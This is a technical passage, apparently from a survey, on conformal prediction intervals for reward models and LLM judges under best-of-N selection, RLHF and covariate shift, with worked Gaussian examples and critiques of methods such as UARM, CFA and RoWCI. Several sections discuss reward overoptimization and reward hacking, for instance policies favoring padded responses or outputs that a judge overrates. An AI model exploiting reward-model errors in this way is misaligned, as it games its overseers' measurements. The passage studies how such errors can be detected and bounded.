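None of these audits reveals errors that the raters share with the judge, because they use the same raters' labels as the standard. Finding shared errors requires labels from a better source, such as specialists with more time, complete test suites or answer keys. Suppose a team checks 300 accepted pairs this way and finds that the rater and judge were both wrong on 24, and only the rater was wrong on 9. The judge's error rate is then (24 − 9)/300, or 5 points, higher against the correct answers than against the ratings. The team can't estimate this difference for questions that no available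 specialist or program can settle.

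## What happens to coverage when a policy is optimized against the reward

Changes in prompts or raters are unrelated to where the reward model is wrong, so errors can go up or down, as they did when thresholds moved between RewardBench and Chatbot Arena. But optimization selects responses by their scores, which favors both good responses and responses the reward model overrates. Both become more common as optimization gets stronger. Intervals centered on the score then miss more often, nearly always because the true grade is below the interval.

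Best-of-N sampling shifts the distribution of responses even though the prompts and raters stay the same. The reference policy could still have written every response that users receive. If raters also judge each text as before, both premises of covariate shift hold, so weighting the calibration set can in principle correct for the shift.

Statisticians call this problem the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is highly accurate on average over randomly assigned past treatments, but the treatment the model ranks best has a true outcome of zero. Splitting the sample doesn't help, because the held-out data, like a conformal calibration set, come from the same past distribution.

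### Best-of-N with Gaussian errors

Let R be the true reward of a response, here the grade a rater would give it, and let E be the reward model's error. Suppose R and E are independent standard normal variables for every prompt, and the score is S = R + E. Under the reference policy, the interval S ± 1.645 contains R exactly when |E| is at most 1.645, which happens 90% of the time.

Coverage under best-of-N follows in four steps.

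1. The score has variance 2, so the highest of N scores is √2 × M, where M is the maximum of N independent standard normals.
2. R and E contribute equally to the variance of S. Given S, the error is therefore normal with mean S/2 and variance 1/2.
3. The selected response's error is then (M + Z)/√2, where Z is another standard normal, independent of M.
4. The interval contains R when this error is at most 1.645 in absolute value, so coverage is P(|M + Z| ≤ 2.326).

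| N | Average score of the selected response | Its average true reward | Coverage of S ± 1.645 | True reward below the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 5% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 85% | 14% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 69% | 31% |
| 256 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 32% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 19% | 81% |

In this example, the true reward keeps rising with N, so optimization works. But the error rises just as fast, while the interval's width stays fixed. Successful optimization is therefore no evidence that the intervals keep their coverage.

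Even before optimization, the interval's reliability depends on the score. It contains the true reward 98% of the time when S = 0 but only 31% of the time when S = 4. Coverage averages 90% under the reference policy because scores near 0 are common and scores near 4 are rare. Best-of-256 makes scores near 4 typical, so average coverage falls.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for the average overstatement under normal errors: (1 − h²) × σ × κ. Here h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the average maximum of N standard normal draws. In the example, with N = 16, the average overstatement is 0.5 × 1.41 × 1.77 = 1.25.

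A filter can cause the same problem with only one candidate. Suppose a change makes a system worse by e, and its measured effect has normal noise with standard deviation e. The measurement is right on average, but if a team accepts the change only when the measured effect is positive, the accepted measurements overstate the true effect by about 1.53e on average. Keeping only responses above a score threshold likewise favors those whose scores are too high by chance.

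#### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The same example can be solved exactly for the KL-penalized objective. The optimal policy's weighting factor, exp(S/β), equals exp(R/β) × exp(E/β), so R and E stay independent. Each is still normal with variance 1, but its mean moves from 0 to 1/β. The KL divergence is 1/β² nats.

Coverage of S ± 1.645 is 74% at β = 1, where the divergence is 1 nat, and 36% at β = 0.5, where the divergence is 4 nats. The penalty limits the loss of coverage by limiting how much the policy changes, regardless of whether the change produces higher quality or larger errors.

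### An interval that survives selection

Centering the interval on S/2, the best prediction of R from the score, solves the problem in the Gaussian example. The residual R − S/2 = (R − E)/2 has variance 1/2, so S/2 ± 1.163 covers R 90% of the time under the reference policy. Because R − E and S = R + E are jointly normal and their covariance is Var(R) − Var(E) = 0, the residual is independent of S.

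Best-of-N selects responses using only their scores, so it can't favor those with large residuals. The selected response's residual has the same distribution as any other response's, so coverage is exactly 90% at every N. The same holds for the KL-penalized policy and any other rule that uses only the scores. The interval is also narrower, at 2.3 points instead of 3.3.

Both intervals are valid conformal intervals for N = 1, and checking their average coverage under the reference policy cannot show which one will keep its coverage after optimization. S/2 ± 1.163 has 90% coverage at each score, while S ± 1.645 has it only on average over scores. Selecting on S changes how often each score occurs but not the distribution of R given S, so S/2 ± 1.163 keeps its 90% coverage.

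Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general version of this correction. When R and E are normal and independent, the score's distance from its mean should be multiplied by Var(R)/(Var(R) + Var(E)). A team that regresses grades on scores before calibrating will estimate this factor without knowing the two variances. The regression step that narrowed the intervals for language-model judges can therefore also offer some protection against selection.

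The protection is weakest at the highest scores. Only about 0.2% of reference responses score above 4, the typical score after best-of-256, so a set of 99 graded responses will usually contain none. The S/2 rule is correct in that range under the Gaussian model, but we can't check it with the calibration data.

#### Calibrating on the selected responses

A team can avoid the Gaussian assumption by running best-of-16 on its calibration prompts and having raters grade only the winners. The graded winners are exchangeable with the winners on new prompts, so the ordinary method gives 90% coverage for the new winners. In the Gaussian example, the interval would widen from S ± 1.645 to about S ± 2.3.

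The resulting guarantee applies to the responses users receive. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines a similar target, selection-conditional coverage, which is the probability that the prediction set contains an example's label, given that a rule selected the example. Grading winners takes a lot of work because each new N or reward model requires new grades, and in reinforcement learning the policy changes at every step.

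### How real reward errors break the correction

The S/2 interval depends on two conditions in the example: the distribution of R given S follows the same simple rule at all scores, and selection depends only on S. Both conditions can fail with real reward models.

#### Rare, large errors

Suppose one response in 1,000 has some feature, such as an odd format, that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its true reward. Under the reference policy, S/2 ± 1.163 still covers 89.9% of responses, and a set of 99 calibration examples has a 91% chance of containing no such response. But if one is among the N candidates, it is almost always selected, and its interval is then about 5 points too high. The chance that none of the candidates has the feature is 0.999 to the power N, so coverage for the selected response is about 89% for N = 16, 70% for N = 256 and 33% for N = 1,000.

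*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the limiting case of heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. It proves that if such errors are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has sufficiently lighter tails, then the average true reward of responses scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all responses as the threshold rises. S/2 keeps rising with the score, so coverage falls toward zero.

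Tests found little sign of heavy tails in practice. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. A search for high-scoring token sequences also found nothing that a policy could usefully exploit, since writing the best sequence 1% of the time would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These tests measured scores rather than errors, and a search can miss exploits, so the results make heavy-tailed errors less likely but still possible.

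#### Errors that depend on quality

If the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, optimization keeps raising the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample showing that this can fail when the error depends on the true reward. In their example, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward model is therefore unbiased at every level of true reward and exactly right about the best and worst responses.

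Strong selection favors mediocre responses with huge errors, because an error of 8 is far more common than a true reward of 8. The paper gives the limit of the average true reward as 0, but it is 1. Among responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, the better ones need a smaller error to reach a high score, so selection favors the top of that range. The paper's conclusion still holds, because the average true reward approaches only 1 while the score grows without bound. Any interval of fixed width around S or S/2 therefore eventually misses the true reward every time.

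Experiments suggest that real errors depend on quality. Gao and colleagues trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a larger "gold" model that stood in for human raters. As they optimized against the smaller models, with N up to 60,000, the gold reward first rose and then fell. It would have kept rising if the errors had been independent and normal, so their correction formula can't describe the whole curve. Kwa and colleagues also attribute the fall to dependence between error and quality.

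*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found a similar fall in accuracy on reasoning problems with known answers. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems, best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu, Wu and Block argue that a large N selects unusual responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and used its prediction error as a penalty. With the penalty, GSM8K accuracy at N = 512 was 81.1%.

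A regression of correctness on score would not describe these results well. The highest-scoring of 512 responses is usually in the top fraction of a percent of scores, where an ordinary calibration set has almost no examples. If accuracy falls in that range, a line fitted to typical responses will wrongly predict that it rises.

The Gaussian model describes some aspects of optimization well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then ran best-of-N with N up to 8,192. The highest gold reward they reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as their model of noisy selection among Gaussian rewards predicts. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. They also prove that,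 in their model, the number of comparisons limits the possible gain in true reward, however hard one optimizes. Any increase in the score beyond that limit is error. But these results concern average rewards. Coverage requires residuals to be independent of the score, and a good fit to averages doesn't establish that.

#### Selection within a prompt

The correction can fail even when every variable is normal, because best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose 80% of the variance in the true reward R comes from differences between prompts, some of which are easy to answer well, and 20% from differences between responses to the same prompt. Suppose also that all of the variance in the error E comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. R and E still have variance 1 over the whole dataset, so the interval S/2 ± 1.163 has 90% coverage under the reference policy.

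Within a prompt, however, real quality accounts for only 0.2 of the 1.2 units of variance in the score. Five-sixths of any advantage a response has over the others is therefore error, but the S/2 rule removes only half of that advantage. Coverage falls to about 79% for best-of-16 and 58% for best-of-256. The selection rule uses the score's rank among responses to the same prompt, which can't be determined from S alone.

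A better prediction would start from the prompt's average score and add one-sixth of the difference between the response's score and that average. To estimate that fraction, a team needs a calibration set with grades for several responses to each prompt. With only one graded response per prompt, they can't separate variation between prompts from variation among responses to the same prompt.

### UARM and interval widths as training weights

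A team might also use the intervals to guide the optimization. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes UARM, a method that reduces the influence of responses with wide intervals.

#### The reward model and its interval

UARM's reward model predicts evenly spaced quantiles of the grade and uses the median as the score. With 20 gaps between neighboring quantiles, each gap should contain the grade 5% of the time. For any number m, the method finds the m neighboring gaps that together cover the narrowest range of grades. The nonconformity score of a graded response is the smallest m for which this range contains the grade.

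The threshold is the calibration score at the usual rank. If the threshold is 18, the interval for a new response is its shortest run of 18 gaps.

#### From width to advantage

The policy then trains with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several responses to a prompt and computes an advantage for each, equal to its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. UARM changes the advantage in three steps.

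1. It converts each interval width into a noise variance, (width/1.645)² at α = 0.1.
2. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards. What remains, or a tiny positive number if nothing remains, is the signal variance.
3. It divides each reward's distance from the group average by the signal's standard deviation, then multiplies by signal variance/(signal variance + that response's noise variance).

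The paper illustrates the problem with a group of four responses whose average reward is 9. A padded, repetitive response scores 20 and a helpful one scores 8, so ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of 1.66 and −0.15. If the padded response has an interval 16 points wide and the other three have intervals 2 points wide, UARM reduces the padded response's advantage to 0.42. But the helpful response's advantage falls to −0.21, so training discourages it more than before. Its advantage stays negative because the padded response's score still raises the group average, and multiplying an advantage by a positive weight can't change its sign.

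The conversion in step 1 also looks wrong. A 90% interval for a normal variable is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, so the formula makes the noise variance four times too large. With the correct factor, the padded response would keep an advantage of 1.10, so much of the suppression in this example comes from the overestimated variance.

Wide intervals can also stop learning almost entirely. An interval 2.6 points wide, typical for coherence grades on a scale from 1 to 5, gives a noise standard deviation of 1.6 under the published formula. If every response has such an interval and the group's rewards vary less than the noise, the signal variance is close to zero and so are all the advantages.

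Interval width is also a poor guide to the errors in the Gaussian example, where the error is equally variable for all responses. Every interval therefore has the same width, and every response gets the same weight. UARM would change the size of the training steps, but training would still select on error. UARM can help when unreliable scores have wide intervals, which requires the reward model to have learned where it is unreliable.

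#### The coverage theorems

UARM's first theorem guarantees marginal coverage of at least 1 − α if a rollout (a response sampled during training) is exchangeable with the calibration set. The calibration set comes from the reward model's training distribution, but after the first updates, rollouts come from a policy optimized for high scores, so the theorem no longer applies to them.

A second theorem gives approximate coverage for individual responses, which would survive optimization if it held for every response. The theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution, a single-peaked grade distribution for each response, and quantile estimates that converge to the true ones. Its proof allows the estimates to be wrong on a set of inputs whose probability under the calibration distribution shrinks toward zero. An optimized policy could still write responses in this set often, especially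 if the reward model overrates them.

The calibrated threshold also affects the policy, because a higher threshold widens the intervals, which changes the advantages and therefore the responses that the policy learns to write. The new responses thus depend on the calibration labels. This dependence is a form of what *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls feedback covariate shift, and it needs a separate correction.

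#### Evidence for UARM

The paper measures how well interval width identifies accurate predictions on existing datasets. For each method, it ranks the test items by estimated uncertainty and reports the prediction error on the most confident half. On HelpSteer, UARM's mean squared error was 0.387, compared with 0.396 for the best competing method and 0.611 for a randomly chosen half. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, UARM's error was 0.013, compared with 0.042 for the next best method.

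These figures show that narrow intervals are associated with small errors on ordinary test items. The results table doesn't report coverage, and its test items are not rollouts from an optimized policy. The abstract says UARM reduces reward hacking, but the paper leaves broader evaluation in online RLHF to future work and warns that severe distribution shift may affect the method's reliability.

*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) later tested UARM's advantages in online training, using a toy task in which GPT-2-small had to pick the highest-ranked candidate. UARM reached 20% accuracy, compared with 24% for ordinary GRPO with interval midpoints as rewards and 39% for the paper's own method. That method compares responses in pairs and gives less weight to comparisons that involve wide intervals, so it can change the sign of an advantage. The experiment used only three random seeds,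 and the results varied widely.

In the same test, the intervals in the UARM runs contained the true reward 94% of the time during optimization, against a target of 90%. However, Lee and colleagues built all the intervals with a weighted method that adjusts to the current policy, so this result is weak evidence about UARM's own calibration. The 94% is also an average over all responses and the full training phase, so coverage could still have been low late in training or among the highest-scoring responses.

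Recalibrating during training is easier when a program can check the answers. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi et al., 2026) uses conformal thresholds to decide how many responses to sample for each math or coding problem. It periodically samples new answers from the current policy on a held-out set of problems and recomputes the thresholds. Each problem has a known answer or a set of tests, so this needs no new labels. Recalibrating a reward model's intervals this way would require people to grade new responses each time. The coverage theorem in *C-GRPO* also applies to a fixed policy, but during training the earlier thresholds influence the policy used in the next calibration.

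### Conformal Feedback Alignment

In *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply conformal prediction before optimization starts. They argue that a preference between two unreliable answers is poor training data even if the judge is sure of it, so their method, CFA, weights each comparison by the reliability of its two answers.

CFA scores an answer by how typical it is of the model's responses to the prompt. If token probabilities are available, the nonconformity score is the negative log-probability of the answer. Otherwise, CFA samples repeatedly and gives lower nonconformity scores to answers that occur often or resemble the most frequent one. It uses 100 calibration examples per dataset to construct two conformal sets, with 50% and 80% coverage. A comparison gets one weight if both answers are in the first set, another if both are in the second, and the average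 if they are in different sets. This weight multiplies the comparison's loss in DPO or in training a reward model.

The coverage guarantee doesn't justify these weights. It applies to the whole set, which contains a correct answer at the chosen rate. For a fixed nonconformity score, the 80% set contains everything in the 50% set plus less typical answers, so membership in the 80% set is weaker evidence that a particular answer is good. Chen and colleagues nevertheless treat the set with higher coverage as more reliable. Neither set measures the probability that the preference label is right.

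The weights may still be useful in practice. Across three language models and three datasets, CFA improved on ordinary DPO or reinforcement learning by 0.3 to 1.6 points on a 100-point scale, as graded by GPT-4o. On summaries, GPT-4o preferred CFA's outputs to those of ordinary DPO in 56% to 64% of comparisons. The preference labels also came from AI systems, so the experiments don't measure agreement with people.

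CFA has less trouble with exchangeability than UARM because it computes its weights on a fixed set of answers. If the calibration prompts are a random sample from the same dataset and the same model answers them, the calibration answers can be exchangeable with that fixed set. But this applies only to the training data. When a policy optimizes against a reward model trained with CFA, it again favors responses that the reward model overrates. Better training data may make those errors smaller, but the conformal sets don't bound them.

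## Weighted conformal prediction with known and estimated weights

Under covariate shift, density ratios convert averages over old examples into averages over new ones, but conformal prediction needs a quantile of the residuals. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* how to weight that quantile and keep a guarantee that holds at any sample size.

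### The weighted quantile

Under covariate shift, the new example's nonconformity score is no longer equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks, but we can compute the probability of each. Imagine seeing the n + 1 examples as an unordered list, without knowing which one is new. If example i is the new one, its input came from the test distribution Q and all the others came from the calibration distribution P. The probability of this arrangement is proportional to

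Q(Xᵢ) × (product of P(Xⱼ) over all the other examples) = w(Xᵢ) × (product of P(Xⱼ) over all n + 1 examples),

where w is the density ratio Q/P. The product on the right is the same whichever example is new. So are the label probabilities, because raters judge the same way under both distributions. The probability that example i is the new one is therefore its density ratio divided by the sum of all n + 1 ratios.

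Tibshirani and colleagues call data of this kind weighted exchangeable. The joint density is the product of one weight function per example and a function that doesn't depend on the order of the examples. If all the weight functions equal 1, the data are exchangeable in the ordinary sense.

Given the list, the new score is a random draw from the n + 1 scores with these probabilities, so it lies at or below their weighted 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α. We don't know the new score, so the method places its share of the weight at infinity. Moving weight upward cannot lower the quantile, so coverage stays at least 1 − α. The full procedure has four steps.

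1. Compute the density ratio of each calibration input and of the new input.
2. Divide each ratio by the sum of all n + 1, which gives every example a share of the weight.
3. Place each calibration example's share at its nonconformity score and the new example's share at infinity.
4. Find q, the smallest value with at most α of the weight above it, and return every label whose nonconformity score is at most q.

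The ratios need to be correct only up to a constant factor, which cancels in step 2. Unlike the ordinary method, the weighted method has no general limit on how far coverage can exceed 1 − α, because one example may carry a large share of the weight.

### A calibration set of summaries and code

In the earlier example, the mix shifts from 80% summaries and 20% code to the reverse, so the density ratios are 0.25 for summaries and 4 for code. Suppose the 99 graded responses are 79 summaries and 20 pieces of code, and the 90th smallest residual is 1.4. Of the nine larger residuals, seven are for code (3.4, 2.9, 2.6, 2.3, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5) and two are for summaries (2.2 and 1.6).

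If we extended the interval 1.4 points either way, it would miss about 29% of grades under the new mix. To correct this, we first add up the calibration weights, which come to 79 × 0.25 + 20 × 4 = 99.75, and then add the new response's weight.

| New response | Share at infinity | Share of each code example | Share of each summary | Threshold q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0.24% | 2.9 |
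| Summary | 0.25% | 4.0% | 0.25% | 2.6 |

For a new piece of code, the weight above 2.9 is 7.7%, the sum of the shares at infinity and at the largest residual. The weight above 2.6 is 11.6%, which is more than 10%, so q is 2.9.

The threshold for a new summary is almost as high, although no calibration summary has a residual above 2.2. The method guarantees 90% coverage only on average over the new mix, which is mostly code. Separate thresholds for each task type would work better here. Applying the rank argument to the 20 code examples also gives a threshold of 2.9 for code, while the threshold for summaries would be below 1.4. Separate thresholds also keep their coverage if the proportions of task types change. Weights are needed when inputs don't fall into a few known groups with enough labels in each.

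### Infinite intervals and effective sample size

If the new example's own share of the weight exceeds α, even the largest calibration residual has too much weight above it, and the interval is infinite. This happens when

w(x) > α/(1 − α) × (sum of the calibration weights).

At α = 0.1, the limit on the test point's weight is one-ninth of the total calibration weight. With equal weights, this gives the ordinary minimum of nine calibration examples. Density ratios average 1 over the calibration distribution, so 99 labels have a total weight of about 99, and the limit is a ratio of about 11.

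If a language makes up 0.5% of the calibration distribution and 10% of new prompts, its density ratio is 20. Every response in that language then gets an infinite interval, or the full scale if grades are bounded. For pairwise judgments, the method returns both verdicts. This is sensible because a calibration set of 99 has a 61% chance of containing no example in that language.

Even when intervals stay finite, unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

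(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size equals n when all weights are equal. In the example with summaries and code, it is 99.75²/325, or about 31, so the 99 labels provide roughly as much information as 31 labels from the new mix.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five variables. They calibrated on a quarter of the data and resampled the test set to create a known covariate shift. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, the ordinary method's average coverage fell from 90.2% without the shift to 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true likelihood ratios brought it back to 90.8%. Coverage then varied more from split to split than it had without the shift, because weighting reduced the effective sample size. The ordinary method's coverage varied by the same amount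 on unshifted data when it used that smaller number of calibration examples.

### Coverage for a single calibration set

The weighted guarantee, like the ordinary one, is marginal. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) bounds the true miss rate for a single set when the ratios are known.

The argument starts from a fixed threshold at which the true miss rate would be α + γ. A calibration set can lead to a higher miss rate only if its threshold falls below this one. This requires at least 1 − α of the calibration weight to lie below the fixed threshold, although the expected share is only 1 − α − γ. A single inequality for how far an average deviates from its mean then bounds the probability that this happens. The variance of that average depends mainly on the density ratios of examples that fall outside the interval.

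These ratios can be much smaller than the largest one. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration distribution and about 1% of the test distribution, so its ratio is 21. Earlier bounds treated the calibration set as 21 times smaller. But at α = 5%, most misses must involve inputs outside the subgroup, where the ratio is close to 1. Pournaderi therefore divides the number of labels by 5.2, the average ratio over the 5% of test inputs with the highest ratios.

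For summaries and code, the corresponding average is 4, because code makes up most of the new mix. The 99 labels are then equivalent to about 25 labels, somewhat fewer than the usual formula for effective sample size gives. If all the misses are on code, Pournaderi's variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points for true coverage, twice what it would be without a shift.

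The theorem guarantees looser bounds, limiting the true miss rate for 95% of calibration sets to 38% with 99 labels and 16% with 1,000. A team can also calibrate at a stricter level to guarantee its original target for most calibration sets. With a target miss rate of 5%, a 5% chance of failure and a largest density ratio of 4, this requires at least 1,100 labels for the intervals to be finite. Pournaderi also proves that any rule that sets a threshold must lose some precision, and that this unavoidable loss grows with the average squared density ratio.

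### Learning the ratio from text

If only the policy has changed, developers can compute density ratios from the probabilities that the two policies assign to each response. When the mix of user prompts changes, they don't have such probabilities for the prompts, so they have to estimate the ratio from samples.

The standard method trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. It needs no labels from human raters. If the classifier gives an input probability c of being new, the estimated ratio is

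c/(1 − c) × (number of old training inputs / number of new training inputs).

With 1,000 inputs of each kind, a text to which the classifier assigns an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 4. In the wing-noise experiment, weights estimated with either logistic regression or random forests gave 91.0% coverage. This was a favorable test, since the data had only five variables and the true ratio had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Even so, the random forests sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

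Errors in the ratio reduce the guarantee. According to a result of Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès that Pournaderi cites, the loss of marginal coverage is at most half the average absolute error of the weights over the calibration distribution. If a team believes that code makes up 60% of new responses when the true figure is 80%, it uses weights of 0.5 for summaries and 3 for code instead of 0.25 and 4. Half the average error is

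0.5 × (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.2,

so the guarantee falls from 90% to 70%. The actual loss is usually smaller. If all misses are on code and the interval misses exactly 10% under the assumed mix, it misses about 13% under the true one.

Prompts and responses have far more than five dimensions, and a long text may never occur twice. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider it infeasible to estimate density ratios on raw prompts. A flexible classifier can separate two samples of text by incidental wording. It then gives old texts weights near zero and new texts very large ones, and the method returns every possible label, so its sets have valid coverage but are useless.

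### What an embedding leaves out

The usual solution is to replace each text X with a simpler representation Z, such as an embedding (a list of a few hundred numbers that reflects the text's meaning) or a task category, because density ratios for Z are easier to estimate. But the covariate shift assumption can fail for Z even when it holds for the full text.

An embedding of answers to medical questions might capture the topic but not whether the answer cites a source. If raters approve 80% of answers with a citation and 40% of those without, and half the calibration answers cite a source, raters approve 60% overall. A new policy that cites a source 90% of the time on the same topics gets 76% approval. Raters judge each text as before, so this is a covariate shift in the text X. But the distribution of the embedding Z hasn't changed, so in terms of Z this is a conditional shift of 16 points,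 which weighting on Z can't correct.

Weights based on Z are sufficient in either of two situations:

- **The texts within each value of Z keep the same distribution.** Tibshirani and colleagues describe a version of this in which a simple variable influences a complicated one, and only the frequency of the simple variable changes. For example, users may send more coding prompts, but the coding prompts themselves are of the same kinds as before.
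- **The nonconformity score has the same distribution given Z under the old and new data.** The texts may then differ in other ways, as long as the differences don't affect how large the model's errors are.

A richer representation makes the second condition more plausible, but it also makes old and new inputs easier to tell apart, so fewer old examples receive useful weight. RLHF makes it harder to choose a representation because optimization can change features of a response that raters notice but a general-purpose embedding omits.

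### Likelihood-ratio regularization

*Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating the likelihood ratio for each input. It uses the quantile loss to fit an input-dependent threshold h(x). This loss is lowest when the threshold exceeds the nonconformity score a fraction 1 − α of the time.

No small change to h can reduce this loss at its minimum, so if h can change by multiples of a function g, coverage weighted by g is 1 − α. When g is the true density ratio, this weighted coverage is the coverage on new inputs. The function class therefore has to include the ratio, but the method doesn't have to identify which function it is.

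A penalty also pulls a multiple of h, say βh, toward the unknown ratio w. The average squared difference over old inputs expands to

average of (βh)² over old inputs − 2 × average of βh over new inputs + a constant.

In the middle term, averaging w × h over old inputs gives the same result as averaging h over new ones, so a team can compute the penalty from unlabeled samples without knowing w.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on images of cells with 1,339 possible genetic treatments, where lighting and other conditions differed between laboratory experiments. Its coverage was off from the 90% target by an average of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a method that combines estimates of the ratio and of the score's quantiles, 4.0 for weighted conformal prediction with a classifier, and 5.4 for conformal prediction without weights.

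These results make the method a reasonable candidate for text, but the main experiments used only images and tabular data. The theorem also subtracts a penalty for any part of the ratio that the chosen functions can't represent. If those functions use an embedding that omits citations, the problem in the medical example remains. Because the fitted threshold is always finite, the method never returns an infinite interval, which would warn users that an input is unlike anything in the calibration set.

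### Domain-shift-aware conformal prediction

Lin and colleagues keep the classifier but train it on prompt embeddings. They also replace the new input's weight with a constant, by default the largest weight in the calibration set. All inputs then share one threshold, and a single unusual prompt can't put most of the weight at infinity.

In the example with summaries and code, the constant is 4, so the threshold is 2.9 for both kinds of response, which is at least as high as the thresholds from the original method. If no new input has a weight above the constant, the sets contain those of the original method, so its guarantee also holds for them when the ratios are correct. An input with a larger weight gets a smaller, more informative set than the original method would return, even though such inputs are the least like the calibration data and the evidence about them is weakest.

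The researchers prove a different bound that doesn't require correct ratios. The loss of coverage depends on how much the distribution of nonconformity scores differs between calibration and test examples, with highly weighted examples counting more. If that distribution changes slowly across the embedding space, the loss is small when the highly weighted calibration prompts are close to the new prompt. Computing the bound requires labels from the new domain.

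Their experiments used multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark with six answer options. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects and for 16 language models. Weighting raised median coverage for every model, and the prediction sets were modestly larger than with unweighted conformal prediction. Coverage improved most for pairs where the unweighted method had the lowest coverage. The correct answers to these questions don't depend on who judges them, so the experiments provide little evidence about preferences, where features missing from an embedding may change what raters choose.

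### Transferable calibration for judges

*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (2026) attributes the failure of weighting in text to "information overload", meaning that the full text of old and new inputs differs in many ways unrelated to the judge's errors. Its method, RoWCI, converts each input into a structured state Z meant to explain those errors, and estimates density ratios only for Z. The paper reports that RoWCI's coverage is closer to the target than that of other methods when the model, the response policy or the topic changes.

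During policy training, Lee and colleagues used weighted intervals adapted from RoWCI. A language-model judge assigns each response one of a few possible states. A regression fitted to labeled responses predicts the reward from the state, and the nonconformity score is the difference between the predicted and true rewards. At every training step, Lee and colleagues sample new responses from the current policy and retrain the classifier that compares old and new states.

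Since the prediction also depends only on Z, the texts within each state can change, as long as the old and new states overlap and the distribution of the true reward given the state is stable. Lee and colleagues assume that this distribution stays approximately the same.

Policy training can break that assumption. The calibration labels are all for responses from the initial policy. If the policy learns to write responses that the judge places in a favorable state for the wrong reasons, the average true reward in that state falls. Retraining the classifier can show that the state has become more common, but not that its average true reward has fallen. For a reward model, a team could test the assumption by having people grade new responses in the most common states.

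### CS-WCP and uncertain group proportions

Shihab and Afrin divide inputs into a few groups, such as task types, and focus on the error in estimating each group's share. CS-WCP builds a prediction set as follows.

1. Count the groups in unlabeled samples of old and new inputs, and compute a confidence interval for each share.
2. Divide the ends of these intervals to get a range of possible density ratios for each group.
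3. Include every label that weighted conformal prediction would include for at least one combination of ratios in these ranges.

If 20 of 60 old inputs and 40 of 80 new ones belong to a group, the estimated ratio of its new share to its old share is 1.5. The 95% intervals for the group's share are about 22% to 47% of old inputs and 39% to 61% of new ones, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.8. CS-WCP uses even wider intervals so that all of them are correct at once with high probability.

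Step 3 needs to check only one combination of ratios for each label. A label belongs in the set if more than α of the total weight falls on the new example and on calibration examples that fit at least as badly. Giving a group more weight makes this condition easier to meet if more than α of the group's examples fit that badly, and harder to meet otherwise. The method therefore uses the highest possible ratio for the groups that make it easier and the lowest for the rest.

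Coverage is at least 1 − α − δ − τ − κ, where δ is the chance that at least one interval for a share is wrong and κ is the conditional shift. The term τ measures how much the inputs within groups have changed. It is the total variation distance between the new inputs and a reweighted mixture of the old groups. A team cannot compute an upper bound on τ or κ from unlabeled data.

If both are zero, separate thresholds for each group solve the same problem without estimating the proportions. The paper doesn't compare CS-WCP with this method. CS-WCP might have an advantage when some groups have too few labels for their own threshold.

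#### Results on new tasks

Shihab and Afrin tested eight language-model judges on 336 transfers between tasks such as math problems, reading comprehension and yes/no questions. The labels were whether an answer was correct, not which answer people preferred. A clustering algorithm divided the questions into three groups. Each transfer had 120 calibration labels and 140 test items, and counted as a failure if measured coverage was below 90%. With so few test items, a method with exactly 90% true coverage on every transfer would fail about half of them by chance.

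The last column of the table is calculated from the coverage and set size. The calculation assumes that no set is empty, so all misses come from sets with a single label.

| Method | Nominal miss rate | Coverage | Failures | Average set size (maximum 2) | Single labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
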